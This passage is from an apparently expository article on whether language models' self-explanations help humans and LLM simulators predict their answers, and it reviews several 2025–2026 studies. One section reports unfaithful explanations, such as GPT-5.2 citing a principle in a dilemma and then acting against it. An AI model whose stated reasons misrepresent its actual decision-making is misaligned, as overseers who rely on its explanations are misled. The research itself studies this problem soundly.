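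The written guidelines may have caused a different problem. They describe the explanation as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", meaning the altered one. But the sample screen shows reasoning about the original question. It explains why Oscars make poor bowling pins and ends with "So the answer is no." A participant who believed the guidelines would copy that "no" with high confidence. The paper's examples of participants' comments suggest that at least some understood the task, but a few who didn't could have lowered accuracy and raised confidence in the second phase.

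### Criteria and persuasive details

Participants also wrote a sentence or two about how they reached each prediction. From these comments, Hong and Roth identify four typical situations.

Explanations helped when they included a criterion that GPT-4 applied again. In the explanation for a question about school lunches, one participant noticed a reference to a programme of free or cheaper lunches for eligible students. The participant inferred that GPT-4's answer relied on few students being guaranteed a lunch, and used this to predict its next answer.

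When the altered question was almost the same as the original, people predicted the same answer even without an explanation and were usually right, so an explanation could only confirm their prediction.

Explanations also helped little when the altered question changed a condition they didn't cover. According to one explanation, a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The altered question changed the conditions, and the participant could not tell whether GPT-4 would still answer yes.

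Finally, a persuasive detail could lead people to a wrong prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs. From that comparison, which did not determine GPT-4's answer, a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

These are selected examples, and Hong and Roth don't say how often each situation occurred. But they fit the table, in which people gained nothing on questions that language models wrote freely and a few points on most of the others. They also show that a free-text self-explanation can give a reader a criterion for the next sentence, which a text classifier's rationale, such as "Keeps 'bad' and 'bland'", does not.

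### Simulators that were allowed to pass

Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models in place of the human participants, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. With chain-of-thought explanations, accuracy rose by an average of 30.2 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 14.9 points for GPT-4.1. With post-hoc explanations, the average gains were 31.5 and 15.6 points. Even the smallest of these gains is more than seven times the gain for people.

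Much of the difference comes from the scoring. People had to predict an answer every time, but the simulators could reply that they couldn't guess, which counted as an error. The table shows their results for GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations and the altered questions that GPT-4 wrote.

| | Weaker, no explanation | Weaker, with explanation | Stronger, no explanation | Stronger, with explanation |
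|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a prediction | 56.6% | 91.4% | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Correct among all questions | 47.6% | 80.7% | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| Correct when it made a prediction | 84.3% | 88.2% | 86.0% | 88.1% |

The weaker simulator's score rose 33 points, mostly because it passed less often. When it made a prediction, its accuracy rose by only 4 points. If a coin flip had replaced every pass, its score would have risen 16 points, from about 69% to 85%, and the stronger simulator's score would have risen about 7 points instead of 15.

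The averages also need some caution because a few of the detailed figures can't be right. In one condition, the weaker simulator supposedly made a prediction for 33.2% of the questions but was correct on 35.8% of all the questions.

However, scoring doesn't explain the whole difference. On the altered questions that GPT-4 wrote, both simulators were right about 81% of the time with explanations, while people were right 47% of the time on a sample of such questions. One possible reason is that GPT-4 was instructed to write follow-up questions whose answers it could confidently guess. It may have written questions whose answers seem obvious to another language model but not to people.

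Hong and Roth also compared people's and simulators' predictions on the questions both had answered. The weaker simulator agreed with people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. For the stronger simulator, agreement averaged across question types was about 57% both with and without explanations. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. So in this study, a simulator's prediction on a given question was a poor guide to a person's, and the stronger simulator matched people no better than the weaker one.

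### Which sentences carry the information

Later in 2026, Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with explanations that come from outside the model. They used SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes questions the passages don't answer. Three small language models each answered 1,204 questions. GPT-5 mini, as the simulator, then predicted the models' answers to other questions about the same passages.

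For the outside explanations, a program altered parts of the passage to find which ones most affected the model's answer. It then put the most important sentence or word into a template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how much each type of explanation increased the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
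|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 points | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Program's selection, reworded by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Post-hoc self-explanation | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single words did not help here. This suggests that short rationales may not work well, although a question about a passage requires more context than the sentiment of a film review. The reworded versions read more smoothly but lost most of the benefit of the full sentence. Chain of thought helped much more than post-hoc explanations, whereas the two had been about equal on StrategyQA. DeepSeek-R1, a second simulator, also gained most from chain of thought.

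But some of that information is about the passage, not the model. For a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, the simulator first predicted that the model would answer 1890. After seeing in the model's chain of thought that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Any careful reader of the passage could have supplied the same information. In another case, a chain of thought about a poisoning led the simulator to predict incorrectly that the model would give no answer, when in fact it named the suspected killer.

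Hong and Roth measured this effect by giving the simulator one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict another model's answers. Llama's chain of thought added 24.0 points when the simulator predicted Llama's own answers, and 18.2 points on average when it predicted the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the gain was therefore not specific to Llama. The remaining quarter is better evidence that a self-explanation reveals something about the model that wrote it.

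### Eighteen models explain their choices

Mayne and colleagues looked for such model-specific information on a larger scale. They turned seven datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave the company. Each question briefly describes a case, and its altered version describes a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age and blood pressure. Using real cases avoids the implausible combinations that a program can create when it changes features arbitrarily. Because the two cases are so similar, most of the outside knowledge relevant to them is the same.

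Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the questions and explained their answers. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, served as simulators. For 7,000 pairs of questions, they predicted each model's second answer from its first, both with and without the explanation. The explanations raised the simulators' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which closed 11% to 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

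Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from another model that gave the same answer. These explanations helped less, even when the other model was stronger. General facts about heart disease can't explain this difference, since a stronger model should know at least as many. This result is the best evidence so far that self-explanations contain some information about the particular model, though all the simulators were LLMs.

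The explanation misled every simulator in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6% to 9% of cases for the leading models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. A reader who trusted this explanation would have expected it to drive on again when Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, but it swerved and killed the four men.

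In most cases, the data didn't support the idea that models misreport their reasons mainly where those reasons would be embarrassing. When models predicted income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely if the two cases differed in education, but no more likely if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they weigh the most important features.

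Each model answered each question only once, which limits what any single failure can show. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, language models can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run is not definitive evidence of faithfulness. If a model gives its usual answer nine times in ten, even someone who understands it perfectly will mispredict a tenth of its answers. GPT-5.2 might have given its unexpected answer by chance. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same dilemma, which makes chance less likely, but repeating the question twenty times would have shown whether chance was the cause.

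### Student models

A *student model* can also substitute for a human participant. It learns to imitate the explained model by training on many of its answers, rather than predicting straight away from an explanation. To compare explanation types, Hong and Roth trained one student on the answers alone and another on the answers and the explanations. Both then predicted answers to new questions without explanations. If the second student does better, it learned something from the explanations that applies beyond the cases they came from. This resembles the train-then-test experiments with people, except that the student sees far more examples.

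Only chain of thought consistently improved the students. The explanations that quoted important sentences had helped GPT-5 mini a good deal, but their effect on the students had little or no relation to that benefit. Hong and Roth computed a rank correlation between the two sets of gains for each type of explanation. With three models and two ways of scoring, each correlation seems to rest on only six pairs of numbers, so the exact values mean little. The difference between the tests still makes sense, because a quoted sentence can help with another question about the same passage but be useless for a passage about something else.

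### Simulators that solve the task themselves

LLM simulators have also replaced people in tests of ordinary text classifiers. In *ConSim* (2025), Poché, Jacovi and colleagues used them to compare explanations based on *concepts*, which are patterns in a classifier's internal numbers, each described by a list of typical words. The simulator receives a description of the task and, in some versions, 20 texts with the classifier's labels, the concepts that matter for each label, or both. It then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts. As in the study by Hase and Bansal, the classifier is right on half of the texts and wrong on the other half, so a simulator that always gives the true label scores 50%. Some methods for finding concepts scored higher than no explanation and others scored lower, and the ranking was consistent.

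In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché and another group of colleagues repeated the experiments. They obtained a similar ranking but found that the explanations made little difference to the predictions. Simulators still scored above 70% on several datasets when given only the task description and the label names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour.

A simulator needs to match many of the classifier's errors to score that high. Agreeing with the classifier on every text that the classifier gets right earns only 50 points. The other 20 must come from the half that the classifier gets wrong, so the simulator has to match at least 40% of the errors. It can probably do this because some texts mislead both models in the same way. For example, one task is to tell from a short biography whether someone is a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. If a surgeon's biography mentions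 only general hospital work, both models may answer "physician".

Adding concepts raised the scores of three of the four simulators by about one to three points, but Llama-3.1-8B did worse with explanations than without them. Highlighted words reliably helped only one simulator, and free-text justifications written by another language model reliably helped none. The quality of the concepts hardly seemed to matter. For dentists, one method listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for the label and another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against it, yet both methods averaged 71.2% on the three medical professions.

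On long film reviews, the simulators judged the true sentiment instead of predicting the classifier's output. Given only the task and label names, every simulator gave the true sentiment more than 90% of the time, and therefore matched the classifier only about half the time. Telling simulators to reproduce the classifier's output, even where they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores. People do something similar when they expect a model to agree with them.

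### Explanations that name the label

*ConSim* addresses this shortcut by replacing the label names with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on. A simulator that recognises a surgeon's biography must then use the examples or explanations to work out which class means "surgeon".

Poché and colleagues showed the weakness of this remedy by testing an explanation that contains only the name of the label. For example, it gives the simulator "surgeon" as the concept behind Class_0, with no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons or why it sometimes mistakes them for physicians. This explanation still scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the best real method. When the simulators could see the label names, it added only 0.2 points.

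Removing the word "surgeon" from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because "operating theatre" reveals the label almost as well. Poché and colleagues recommend including this empty explanation as a baseline in every such test, to measure what a method adds beyond the label. They also recommend several simulators, more texts that the classifier gets wrong, and tasks that a language model can't already solve. Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones might make better use of explanations.

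### What a simulator's score implies about people

A simulator's gain from seeing an explanation can show that the explanation contains usable information about the model, but only with controls like those in the studies above. These controls measure the simulator's score without an explanation, with a different model's explanation, and with an explanation that only leaks the label. Mayne and colleagues' comparison with other models' explanations is much more informative than a raw score of 80%.

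But the gain doesn't show that people would find the information. A simulator can keep 20 examples in view while it predicts, whereas people forget them. It may also have been trained on the same texts as the model it predicts, so it can guess many answers by giving its own. Poor results from a simulator don't show that people would do poorly either. If it doesn't use the explanations because it can already solve the task, its score doesn't measure how much they would help someone who reads them. People did learn from a few heatmaps that a classifier relied on snow instead of huskies.

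Direct comparisons between simulators and people have given conflicting results. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the yes-or-no questions, two people reached 0.50 on average, a person and GPT-4 reached 0.49, and a person and GPT-3 reached 0.34. GPT-4 therefore seemed about as good a substitute as another person. In the study with volunteers, simulators agreed with people only slightly more often than expected by chance.

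The tasks were different enough to explain this. Chen's annotators, who had passed an exam, judged what an explanation logically implies, and GPT-4 can make that judgement much as they do. The volunteers had to guess GPT-4's actual answers, using their own theories about how it behaves. Someone who uses a language model at work is more like the volunteers. When Chen and colleagues asked which of two replies a model would prefer, the annotators agreed so little with each other (0.27) that GPT-4's 0.30 is little reason to rely on its judgement.

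People may also want explanations for purposes other than prediction. Jingyi Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's *utility*, meaning whether it helps users achieve their goal, from its faithfulness and plausibility. It includes a study of how people use evidence and explanations to check a fact-checking model's verdicts. Someone checking a verdict needs to notice when it is wrong, but an explanation that makes the verdict easy to predict could also make a wrong one more convincing.

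Simulators are still cheap enough to run on thousands of questions, so researchers can use them to discard those that anyone could answer without an explanation. They could then put a few hundred of the remaining questions to both people and the simulator under the same rules, with no option to pass. If people and the simulator benefit from the same explanations, the simulator's results on the other questions become more credible.
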